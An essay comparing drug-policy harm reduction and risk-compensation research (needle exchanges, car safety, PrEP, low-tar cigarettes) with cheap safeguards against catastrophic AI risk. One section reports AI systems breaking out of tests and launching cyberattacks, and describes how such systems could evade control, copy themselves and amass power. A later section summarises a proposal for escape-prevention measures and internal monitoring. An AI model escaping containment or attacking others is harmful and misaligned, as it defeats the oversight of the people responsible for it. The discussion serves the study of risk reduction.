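# Public-health harm reduction as a model for reducing risk from AI

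## What is harm reduction, and what would it mean for AI?

Harm reduction is a public-health approach that lowers the damage an activity does without requiring people to stop it. It developed in response to illegal drug use, and its best-known measures are clean needles for people who inject drugs and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, including those from heroin. A few writers have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They expect some companies to keep building dangerous AI systems whatever anyone advises. If so, a cheap safeguard that such a company will tolerate is worth having, even though the company continues to build those systems.

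A widely used definition comes from the International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010), a position statement about helping people "unable or unwilling to stop" using drugs. Harm reduction policies need not reduce drug use. The association presents them as a complement to prevention and treatment, and considers abstinence desirable but hard to achieve. The association is now called Harm Reduction International, and its *What is Harm Reduction?* now includes damage from drug laws and policing among the harms to reduce.

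Des Jarlais (2017), in *Harm reduction in the USA*, names pragmatism and respect for the human rights of people who use drugs as the two basic components of harm reduction. Only pragmatism has an obvious use for AI, because a company that builds AI is not a sick or stigmatised person, and the case for cheap safeguards does not rest on compassion for it.

### Amsterdam, Edinburgh and Liverpool

In 1983 the main pharmacy in central Amsterdam stopped selling cheap injecting equipment because customers complained. Clean needles became scarcer, which raised fears of a hepatitis B outbreak, and the Junkiebond, a union of drug users, pressed for free ones. The city's health service worried about used needles on the street, so the two sides agreed that users would trade in old needles for new ones. The world's first needle exchange opened in 1984, as van Santen, Coutinho and colleagues (2021) recount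 in *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs*.

HIV was not yet the reason for the exchange. Some doctors and the union thought the exchange made an HIV epidemic among drug users unlikely. Then researchers tested 308 drug users and reported in 1986 that 28% of those without AIDS symptoms had HIV antibodies. The city expanded the programme from 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

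In Edinburgh, meanwhile, HIV had spread among people who injected drugs after clean needles ran out. The city's main supplier had closed, and local pharmacists had stopped selling needles to drug users at the request of the police. Doctors later tested stored blood from 164 people who injected drugs, and 51% of the samples were positive for HIV. Members of the group described gatherings of 10 to 20 people who shared one syringe. This account comes from *The history of needle sharing*, published by Exchange Supplies, which sells injecting equipment, but the figures come from a 1986 paper in the *British Medical Journal*.

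Liverpool opened a needle exchange in October 1986, before HIV had taken hold there, in a converted toilet next to the city's drug dependency unit. Supplying the needles was technically illegal. According to Shapiro, in *Guerrilla public health*, the head of the local drugs squad agreed not to arrest people for carrying them, and about 300 people who had never been in contact with a drug service came in the first few weeks. In January 1987 Russell Newcombe, a researcher in the city, published "High Time for Harm Reduction", which extended the idea from heroin injectors to everyone who uses illicit drugs. In 1988 the government's drug advisers published a report that put stopping HIV ahead of getting people off drugs. Its list of goals began with reducing needle sharing and ended with abstinence.

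Drug users were protecting one another before officials had a name for harm reduction. INPUD's *We Need to Talk About ... The History of Harm Reduction*, an opinion piece from an international network of people who use drugs, rejects the common claim that it was invented in Liverpool. The Junkiebond's role in Amsterdam supports that view. So does Vital City's *Reduce Harm, Save Lives*, whose author was injecting heroin and cocaine in New York in 1986 when a friend's girlfriend taught her to clean needles with bleach.

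### The services

Needle exchanges give out sterile needles and syringes, and usually take back used ones, so that people who inject drugs do not pass on HIV and hepatitis by sharing.

Naloxone blocks the effects of heroin and similar drugs. Programmes give it to drug users and their friends and families, because they are the most likely to be present when someone overdoses.

In a supervised consumption room, people take drugs while staff watch and can step in if something goes wrong. The first official one in the Netherlands opened in Maastricht in 1996.

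Prescribed supply means a doctor provides the drug itself, or a substitute such as methadone, in place of street drugs. From 1926, British doctors could prescribe heroin to addicted patients as a last resort. The Netherlands made heroin a prescribed medicine in 2009, after a trial that compared methadone alone with methadone plus heroin.

Harm Reduction International counts 93 countries with needle exchanges and 94 that offer methadone or a similar treatment, but only 18 with consumption rooms.

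### What the approach assumes

Harm reduction makes sense only if the activity will continue. For drug use, this means that at any given time many users will not quit, despite the strongest efforts to persuade or prevent them, even if they quit later. When the British government set up pilot syringe exchanges in 1987, it restricted them to people who were already injecting and could not or would not stop. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, a study of Amsterdam drug users, describes a similar Dutch approach, in which the ultimate goal is to end drug use and the policy until then is to limit the damage.

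Harm reduction also requires a way to lower the harm per use, meaning the average damage that one instance of the activity does. This was possible with injected heroin because much of the damage came from a virus on the needle, not from the drug. Des Jarlais draws a similar lesson from methadone maintenance, a long-term treatment for heroin addiction that American doctors developed well before AIDS. In his account, many of the problems of drug use came from how long a particular drug lasts and how people take it, and a doctor can change both. It is much less clear how far the danger of an AI system can be reduced without making it less useful.

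The last assumption is that safer conditions will not increase use enough to cancel the gain. Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use, so it can rise even if each use becomes safer. When two Dutch scientists presented needle exchange at an American conference in 1986, some in the audience, including representatives of African American communities hit hard by heroin, feared that free needles would lead people to start injecting and that this could outweigh the protection against infection. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

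### Why some researchers fear a catastrophe from AI

Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, train a very large neural network on enormous amounts of data rather than writing the system line by line. They then adjust the network until it behaves acceptably in tests. The resulting system can be highly capable without anyone knowing quite what it will do in untested situations. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

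*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A malicious person could use an AI system to learn how to build weapons of mass destruction, or a system could evade its makers' control, acquire resources, copy itself and amass power. The paper sets a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe, at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The researchers who worry most are concerned about harm to a large part of humanity, such as a lasting loss of human control over AI.

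Small versions of the second route have already occurred. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test without instruction and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of Britain's AI Security Institute. Newport argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that reckless experimenters caused the first incident by taking a common kind of AI agent, removing its restrictions and containing it poorly. But people who want cheap safeguards are worried about just this case, a careless developer with a powerful system, so they can accept Newport's account of the incident without accepting his scepticism about superintelligence.

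Other critics object to the focus on catastrophic risk. In September 2026 leaders of the top developers publicly warned of runaway systems and human extinction. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object that such warnings crowd out attention to what AI is doing to people and their rights now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence will backfire if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, and recommends resilience instead. That argument applies most strongly to expensive or coercive measures, because an inexpensive safeguard does little damage if the fear behind it proves mistaken.

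### Ten people at a careless company

The clearest case of harm-reduction reasoning about AI is *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), a short essay that does not use the term. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on safeguards against misaligned AI, published it in January 2025. The essay is about what worried employees could do at a developer that mostly ignores them, and it begins with four levels of caution.

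The developer at the top aims for a "safety case", an argument that the risk from its systems is minimal. Shlegeris defines this as under a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and under a 5% chance even if a system tries hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that developers can hold themselves to that standard under competition. The second developer is reasonable but so rushed that it has little time to be careful. The third is just as rushed but unreasonable, bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The last is a company or country in an existential war that considers an AI takeover no worse than its enemy winning, so much larger gambles make sense for it.

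The ten people work for the rushed and unreasonable developer, which claims to care about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. The company is loosely run, so staff who want to do something can often just do it. The ten have almost no political capital. According to Shlegeris, the most they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. If a more capable system is dangerous, they cannot get the company to hold it back.

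That position limits the measures they can take. The ten control perhaps 3% of the company's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, so their measures must use little of it. The measures must also be very easy to comply with, because the company will scrap any that make a colleague's work harder. The team can run something complicated as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with the complications.

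Britain's first needle exchanges followed similar rules. They had no waiting lists, asked for very little information and did not require anyone to give up drugs, because every extra demand would have driven away some of the people they wanted to reach.

Shlegeris sees three uses for the ten people's time. They could gather concrete evidence of danger, which might make the company more willing to act. They could also install measures that make an escape less likely, and do research towards an AI system they could trust with more of the work. He expects most people who worry about catastrophe to be outside the careless company, so he wants them to produce research that the ten can use. If one irresponsible company is well ahead, the more responsible companies behind it should perhaps put such research before the safety of their own products. He thinks the ten could substantially reduce the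 risk their company poses if they were really thoughtful about it.

Replies to the essay were sceptical about its practicality. One commenter, Rohin, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's workflow harder, and that Shlegeris was underestimating how complicated the companies and their production systems are. Rohin made one exception for monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, which would inconvenience some people but probably not many. Another commenter agreed, arguing that a hurried company treats a thing that barely works as finished, and that whoever wants to change it must offer a benefit to set against the risk of breaking it. A third suggested getting around this with safeguards that also improve the product, for instance by catching users' attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

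Commenters also disputed the 3% figure for compute. Ten people among a thousand researchers would suggest 1%. A defender of the higher figure argued that some requests would look so obviously reasonable that the team could get more than its headcount implied. Rohin suggested a lower figure, perhaps 0.3%, because the company must consider the team's work less useful than everyone else's, or others would already be doing it. Another commenter recalled that OpenAI had promised its own safety team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, and had not delivered it. This commenter thought 3% of all compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised.

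The dispute over compute matters less than it seems, since Rohin thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work. The objection about workflow is more serious. If nearly every worthwhile measure gets in somebody's way, the ten need bargaining power, which they lack in the scenario. Shlegeris conceded that some of them would need unusual hustle and political skill. Commenters added that a company might isolate its teams from one another, stop hiring people who share their concerns, or move its most dangerous project into a small trusted group that the ten never see.

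### Matching the parts

Two pieces explicitly apply harm reduction to AI. Gonzalez and Gonzalez, writing in 2023 for an association of financial risk managers, recommend it as a middle way between shutting AI down and letting it grow unchecked. They use the term loosely, applying it to topics from privacy and bias to public education, and do not ask whether the evidence from drug policy would hold for AI companies. *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, a brief post on the forum LessWrong, is more relevant. Its author recalls how AIDS activists in Philadelphia illegally handed out clean needles in the early 1990s, were arrested, and eventually won a legal exemption. The author disapproves of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but expects developers to pursue it anyway and would rather they did so securely.

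Neither piece works the comparison out in detail. Its main parts would match up roughly like this:

| Drug policy | AI | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug user | Developer | Carries on despite the danger |
| Clean needle | Cheap safeguard | Lowers the harm per use and asks little in return |
| Naloxone | Emergency response after a failure | Limits the damage once something has gone wrong |
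| Prescribed supply | Careful developer that builds the dangerous system first | Puts a more careful supplier in place of a careless one |

The first two rows fit Shlegeris's scenario well, except that the ten employees trying to reduce the risk work for the company whose behaviour alarms them. They need that company's consent, whereas Liverpool's needle exchange needed the consent of the police.

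The naloxone row has few AI examples so far. China divides emergency response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and has issued guidelines that apply this scheme to AI. Naloxone belongs to the rescue phase. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the two earlier phases, and say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. California law does bear on rescue, since it requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a report only alerts someone, whereas a person carrying naloxone can reverse an overdose on the spot.

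Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent of prescribed supply. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, argued in an interview with Wiblin that the company is managing to race to win while putting safety first. The comparison with harm reduction is weakest here, because a clinic that prescribes heroin draws customers away from dealers and has no reason to make the drug stronger, while a careful AI developer has to keep making its systems more capable to stay ahead.

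A commenter replying to *AI Security is Harm Reduction* suspects that developers claim they will continue no matter what, and put their resources into dangerous acceleration, because they know other people will step in to make it safer. If that is right, the offer of help would be part of the reason developers continue. By contrast, the drug users for whom Amsterdam and Liverpool set up needle exchanges were injecting before anyone offered them clean needles.

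## When does making an activity safer increase the total harm?

Making an activity safer increases total harm only if people respond by doing much more of it or by doing it more dangerously. How much more depends on how effective the safeguard is. If it halves the harm from each use, for example, total harm rises only if use more than doubles.

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who studies drug policy, set out the framework in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). He distinguished three ways to limit the damage from a risky behaviour: persuading people not to take part, persuading those who do to do it less, and making each occasion less harmful. He used the framework to examine the common complaint that harm reduction "sends the wrong message". A working group on drug policy had already stated the formula for total harm in 1995, in a passage Marlatt quotes in *Harm Reduction*.

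The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter from a report on tobacco, describes how use could grow once a habit becomes less dangerous. More people may start, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may go back. People who would have continued anyway may indulge more often.

### The break-even point

Call the amount of use U and the harm per use h, so that total harm is U × h. A safeguard cuts the harm per use by a fraction r, which leaves (1 − r)h. Use then grows by a fraction g, to (1 + g)U. The new total is (1 + g)(1 − r) times the old one. It is lower than before if (1 + g)(1 − r) is less than 1, which rearranges to

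g < r / (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the rise in use that exactly cancels the safeguard.

| Cut in harm per use | Rise in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |
| 99% | 9,900% |

A safeguard that halves the harm per use increases total harm only if use more than doubles, but one that cuts it by a tenth does so if use rises by more than a ninth. Risk compensation is therefore a more serious concern for weak safeguards. The low-resource measures available to the ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario are unlikely to halve the danger of a powerful AI system, so the top rows of the table are the most relevant to them.

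Risk compensation is partial when use rises by less than the break-even amount, so total harm still falls, but by less than it would have if nobody had changed their behaviour. Compensation is full when use rises by exactly the break-even amount, which leaves total harm unchanged. It is more than full when use rises further, and the safeguard increases total harm only in this case. For example, if a safeguard halves the harm per use and use rises by 20%, total harm falls to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of its old level. That is a cut of 40% instead of 50%, so compensation has cancelled a fifth of the gain. This share always equals the actual rise in use divided by the break-even rise, here 20% divided by 100%.

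People can also compensate by taking more risk each time, without doing the activity more often. A driver with better brakes may drive the same distance faster, so the harm per mile falls by less than the engineers promised. This lowers r in the formula. If r falls to zero, the break-even point is also zero, and any growth in use adds to the total harm.

Researchers often call all of this moral hazard, a term from insurance. Insured drivers may take less care because the insurer will pay for part of the damage, as Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the road-safety literature. The term doesn't fit a driver who speeds up because of better brakes, since nobody else has agreed to cover the cost.

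### Peltzman and the safety of cars

The best-known claim of full compensation concerns American cars. In the 1960s the federal government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, penetration-resistant windscreens, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems. The economist Sam Peltzman tested the effect of these rules in 1975. Using accident data from 1947 to 1972, he estimated how death rates had varied with income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers before the rules, then projected the rates forward. Deaths after the rules were no lower than the projection. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

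Peltzman's explanation was that drivers want something he called driving intensity, such as speed and thrills, and accept danger to get it. Safer cars reduce the danger that comes with a given level of intensity, so drivers choose more of it. This reasoning predicts the direction of the response but not its size. A driver could give up a tenth of the new safety for speed, or all of it. The claim that drivers fully offset the safety gain therefore rested entirely on the data. Peltzman was more guarded in his monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, whose abstract describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

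Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and the federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some compensation, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no compensation.

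The idea survived these corrections because some studies found more deaths among people outside the cars. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise after a seat-belt law, a likely reason is that belted drivers are taking less care. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983. A study requested by Parliament, which Vrolix summarises, found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. The study's statisticians would not rule out other causes. In the United States, data from all 50 states for 1975 to 1987 showed that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Direct observations of drivers are less consistent. People in one go-kart experiment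 drove faster once they put a belt on, but drivers in Newfoundland did not speed up or follow more closely after the province passed its belt law.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests of car-safety policy have found some compensation, but that they used aggregate data. Totals for a whole state or country change for many reasons, so the estimates vary. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, thought compensation was large enough to leave only a modest net benefit from requiring belts and airbags, though they admitted that their estimate of compensation was imprecise. The Institute of Medicine cites the same work for an estimate that airbags reduce deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%. The Institute concludes that drivers of safer cars do speed more, but that deaths and injuries still fall overall.

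The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a bolder theory, that compensation is always close to full in the long run. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it, so only a change in the target can make roads safer. His favourite example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their old level. But nobody can measure the target, so the theory can explain any result by assuming that the target stayed the same if accidents stay level and that it changed if they fall. Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, repeats this objection from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, and concludes that compensation usually shrinks the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it.

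### Hedlund's four conditions

If compensation is sometimes negligible and sometimes large, it would help to know in advance which to expect. James Hedlund tried to answer that in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000. His review of the evidence produced four conditions, which Vrolix and Masliah both set out:

- People notice the safety measure.
- It affects them, by changing how the task feels or how safe they think they are.
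- They have a motive to take more risk.
- They are free to change what they do.

According to Hedlund, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if they do not notice it, if it does not affect them, if it gives them no reason to act differently, or if their behaviour is tightly controlled. Any one of these should be enough to keep the response small. A stronger guard rail, for example, saves the driver who hits it without giving anyone a reason to drive differently.

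Elvik's list overlaps with Hedlund's and adds two points. Larger engineering improvements provoke larger changes in behaviour, so although the break-even table shows that a stronger safeguard is harder to cancel out, people are likely to respond to it more. He also expected people to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Drivers notice improved brakes every time they slow down, but most never see their airbag deploy.

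Airbags do not fit the rule perfectly. When American car models gained airbags between 1989 and 1993, their injury claims rose relative to those of other models, but a year-by-year breakdown showed the effect in only two of the four periods. The researchers concluded that people drove airbag-equipped cars more aggressively. This is hard to reconcile with the large fall in deaths that Chirinko and Harper attributed to airbags, and insurance claims measure how people drive only indirectly.

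People also respond differently to safety measures. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli drivers, cites an experiment in which male cyclists rode faster with a helmet on but women did not. An average over everyone can hide a strong response among the few people most inclined to take risks.

### Brakes and racing cars

Antilock brakes meet all four conditions. They release and reapply many times a second so that the wheels do not lock, which lets the driver keep steering in an emergency stop. Drivers can feel the system working, it makes slippery roads easier to handle, driving faster saves time, and drivers choose their own speed.

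*Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes the strongest test, in which Munich taxi drivers were randomly assigned to cars with or without antilock brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious people may choose to buy safer cars, which would hide any compensation. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior in 1985 and 1986. Taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference could have been chance. Drivers with antilock brakes went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. This looks like full compensation, though taxi drivers have an unusually strong motive to drive faster, since a quicker trip leaves time for another fare.

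American crash records seemed consistent with the Munich results for fatal crashes, but not for crashes overall. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) analysed data from 1995 to 2007 for the national road-safety agency and found that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. In cars, fatal crashes in which the vehicle left the road rose by 9%, while fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13% and those with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 12%. Across crashes of every severity, the brakes cut the total by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans.

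Full compensation by drivers would produce a net effect of zero on deaths, but this result alone does not prove that they compensated. In the early 1990s antilock brakes were associated with a 28% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes, and many drivers did not yet know how to use them. The increase shrank after safety officials ran a campaign telling drivers to keep their foot pressed on the brake, but Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for the part that remained. Another study, in Vrolix's review, found that cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on a wet road and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The higher risk of being hit from behind could occur without reckless driving, because a car that stops quickly is harder for a following car without antilock brakes to avoid. But researchers did find compensation when they observed drivers directly.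 Oslo taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front at a gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

Motor racing is an extreme case of Hedlund's third condition, because a driver's job is to win and taking risks helps. In 2007, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, to test whether drivers take more risks when their cars are safer. The records identify who crashed and when, so the study did not have to rely on national totals, which weaken most studies of ordinary roads. Drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell. The response seems to have been larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 had, on average, no effect on the number of driver casualties.

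The Formula One result is also evidence against Elvik's distinction between preventing accidents and making them less severe. Racing drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying once they had crashed. They would have known roughly what that chance was because drivers died regularly in the sport, whereas an ordinary motorist can go for years without thinking about it.

### A vaccine and a pill

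Human papillomavirus is a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. When a vaccine arrived in 2006, some parents and politicians feared that protecting girls against the virus would encourage them to have sex earlier or less carefully. Leah Smith and colleagues examined this in 2015 using the health records of about 260,000 girls in Ontario, which began offering the vaccine free in schools in 2007. They compared girls just too old for the programme with girls just young enough to qualify, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. The programme did not increase pregnancies or other sexually transmitted infections.

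Simply comparing vaccinated girls with unvaccinated ones could have given the wrong answer, because girls who were already at higher risk were more likely to get the vaccine. Anupam Jena and colleagues, also in 2015, studied American insurance records and found more sexually transmitted infections among vaccinated girls in the year after vaccination, at 6.8 per thousand against 4.2 among unvaccinated girls. The year before, the rates were 4.3 and 2.8, so infections had grown at about the same rate in both groups.

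Hedlund's conditions predict this. A vaccinated girl feels no different afterwards and may not know which diseases the injection was for. The risk of cervical cancer decades later probably never stopped her from having sex, so removing it gives her little new reason to start. Her risks of pregnancy and other infections are unchanged. Condoms in schools are more visible than a vaccine, but four studies reviewed by the Institute of Medicine found little evidence that handing them out led more students to have sex. Several of the programmes also did not increase condom use, so students had little added safety to offset with riskier behaviour.

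Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that HIV-negative people take to avoid infection, often as a daily pill. It meets every condition, because users know they are taking it, it relieves a fear that shaped their sex lives, many prefer sex without condoms, and nobody supervises them. Condom use fell, as expected. Martin Holt and colleagues surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney each year and found that, from 2013 to 2017, PrEP use among HIV-negative men rose from 2% to 24%, while the share of men with casual partners who always used condoms fell from 46% to 31%.

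New HIV infections still fell. New South Wales gave PrEP to 3,700 high-risk men in 2016, and HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men across the state fell from 295 in the year before to 221 in the year after. The drop in condom use did not do more harm because PrEP taken reliably cuts the risk of getting HIV from sex by about 99%. As the break-even table shows, exposure would have to rise about a hundredfold to cancel that benefit.

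The same pill does nothing against syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia. For those infections r is zero, and any extra sex without condoms adds to the harm. Among Australian men who joined a PrEP study in Victoria, diagnoses of these infections rose from 69.5 to 98.4 per hundred person-years. Much of that increase came from more frequent testing, and the rise was about 12% after Michael Traeger and colleagues adjusted for it. Compensation was therefore partial for HIV and more than full for the other infections. Whether total harm fell depends on how serious each disease is. Preventing HIV, which is lifelong and kills without treatment, outweighs a modest rise in infections that antibiotics can usually cure.

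Some HIV researchers reject the comparison with drivers altogether. *Give PrEP a chance* argues for moving on from risk compensation, which assumes that people keep to a level of risk they find acceptable, and points out that Peltzman's original results were wrong. The objection has some merit, because a man who replaces condoms with PrEP has exchanged one protection against HIV for a better one, and it is inaccurate to call that reckless. But the extra cases of other infections still occur.

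### Low-tar cigarettes

Low-tar cigarettes are the clearest warning among these cases, because the product was never much safer. From the 1960s, American cigarette makers sold brands that gave low tar and nicotine readings on a smoking machine. Many had tiny holes in the filter that mixed air into the smoke. The machine took puffs of a fixed size and left the holes open. Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they inhaled more deeply, puffed more often and covered the holes with their fingers or lips. As a result, they took in far more tar than the readings implied.

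In a 2004 study, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues compared lung-cancer deaths among more than 900,000 American adults. Smokers of medium-tar, low-tar and very-low-tar cigarettes faced much the same risk. Deeper inhaling had cancelled out the promised reduction, so any increase in the number of cigarettes smoked would add to the total harm.

All four of Hedlund's conditions hold, although smokers had a different motive from drivers. They inhaled more deeply because they were getting too little nicotine, and would have done so even if they had never heard that the cigarettes were safer. The belief that the cigarettes were safer did a different kind of harm, by giving worried smokers a reason to switch brands instead of quitting. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that manufacturers had marketed "light" and "low tar" cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that they were not, and in 2009 Congress banned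 such labels.

The real reduction in harm per cigarette was close to zero, so every smoker who would otherwise have quit added to the total harm. Nobody knows exactly how many there were, but it would not have taken many to outweigh the reduction.

What went wrong fits a model by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, which Vrolix describes, in which danger grows when people's sense of safety rises faster than their actual safety. This can also happen with a device that works. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but early versions could not detect stationary objects. In a driving simulator, people using it ran into a stationary queue more often than people driving unaided, even though the researchers had told the users about the limitation beforehand.

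## Do needle exchanges lead to more drug use?

People who already inject drugs do not seem to inject more when they can use a needle exchange. The most serious contrary evidence is that opioid deaths rose faster in American counties that opened exchanges after the arrival of fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, than in counties without exchanges.

Both findings could be right, because a clean needle prevents infections but doesn't prevent overdoses. Injecting would have to rise a lot to cancel out the reduction in HIV infections. But any rise in injecting would lead to more overdoses, unless the exchange also does something to prevent them.

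### HIV and hepatitis C

*Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (Aspinall et al., 2014) pooled 12 studies with at least 12,000 person-years of follow-up. People who used exchanges had about a third less risk of catching HIV (a risk ratio of 0.66). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 0.43 to 1.01, so it just included no effect. In the six better studies, the risk was 58% lower (a ratio of 0.42, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.81). The reviewers thought other services had probably contributed to the reduction.

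These figures already include the effect of any risk compensation among the people studied. If clients injected more often because they had clean needles, the pooled ratio also counts the infections caused by those extra injections. So HIV fell on balance whether or not injecting rose, and the HIV figures alone cannot show whether it did.

In *Interventions to prevent HIV and Hepatitis C among people who inject drugs*, Palmateer, Hamill and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence and judged it sufficient to conclude that needle programmes can reduce HIV transmission, and that substitution treatment, such as methadone, can reduce transmission of both HIV and hepatitis C.

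Hepatitis C is harder than HIV to control with clean needles alone because it spreads more easily between people who inject. Researchers at a Swedish exchange reported in 2011 that HIV transmission was minimal while hepatitis C kept spreading. Results look better where drug users can also get substitution treatment. In 2023 van Santen and colleagues pooled data from Amsterdam, Vancouver and Melbourne, and found that comprehensive needle provision and substitution treatment reduced new infections with both viruses. This is probably because substitution treatment reduces how often people inject, as well as the exchange making each injection cleaner.

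In Kenya, needle programmes were linked to less syringe sharing, and substitution treatment to less frequent injecting. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* draws on surveys of 4,897 people who inject drugs, taken while needle programmes grew from reaching nobody to reaching more than 80% of them. People who used a needle programme had 69% lower odds of having shared a syringe the last time they injected. People on substitution treatment injected about a fifth as often as those who were not.

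Few countries provide needles on anything like that scale. *Addressing policy barriers to scaling up needle and syringe programmes* (Fontaine, Day and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2% of people who inject drugs live in countries with high coverage.

### The Anchorage trial

Most studies of exchanges compare people who chose to use one with people who did not. Dennis Fisher's team instead assigned people at random, as the Munich researchers had done with taxi drivers. Their trial ran in Anchorage, Alaska, from May 1997 to June 2000 (Fisher, Fenaughty and colleagues, 2003, *Needle exchange and injection drug use frequency*).

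The researchers could not ethically leave half the participants without clean needles, but Alaskan pharmacies could legally sell syringes without a prescription. So they gave one group access to a needle exchange and trained the other to buy syringes. According to Relias Media's *Needle exchanges do not boost drug use, study says*, they gave the second group maps of the pharmacies, told them what to say and what not to say, and showed them how to keep track of which pharmacies were likely to sell.

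Fisher and his colleagues recruited 653 people who injected drugs and randomised 600 of them. They asked each person how many times they had injected in the previous 30 days, and tested their urine for drugs. The groups did not differ over time in the number of injections or the share of urine tests positive for morphine or amphetamine. Cocaine use fell slightly more in the exchange group. Fisher's team called these results the strongest evidence to date that exchanges do not increase injecting.

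The trial is good evidence only about whether an exchange leads to more injecting than pharmacies do, because both groups had a legal source of sterile needles. An exchange is free, brings drug users together and might look like official approval, but none of that seems to have increased injecting. If easy access to clean needles from any source encourages injecting, though, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would have missed it.

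The trial also could not detect an effect on people who had never injected drugs, because every participant already injected them. Its 600 participants were far too few to compare deaths. And the trial took place years before fentanyl became common, when an extra injection was less likely to kill.

The researchers interviewed 426 of the 600 participants after six months and 369 after a year, though they saw 490 at least once. Mackey, Beech and Williams (2023), in *Effectiveness of Syringe Services Programs*, a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, rated the trial as having "some concerns" about bias. They noted that participants knew which group they were in and reported their own injecting, and that it was unclear which people the main analysis covered. The urine tests partly make up for the reliance on self-reports, but they show whether someone used a drug, not how often. The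 researchers could have missed a small increase in injecting.

### Injecting and treatment over time

Mackey and colleagues list six cohort studies that followed exchange users and other injectors and compared how often they injected. The studies come mainly from American cities and Amsterdam, and the longest lasted five years. They are weaker evidence than the trial. One New York study left out 45% of eligible people because they had not completed four interviews, and it did not adjust for differences between the groups. In Amsterdam, only 41% of participants came back for a second interview.

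The results of a Seattle cohort study are among the more favourable to exchanges. *Reduced injection frequency and increased entry and retention in drug treatment* (2000) compared people who had never used an exchange, people who had used one in the past, and people who used one during the study year. Former exchange users were more likely than people who had never used one to report injecting less often. Exchange users were also more likely to enter methadone treatment and stay in it.

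The result for former users of the exchange is hard to interpret because people who stop injecting no longer need needles and so stop visiting. Cutting down could be the reason they left rather than a benefit of having attended.

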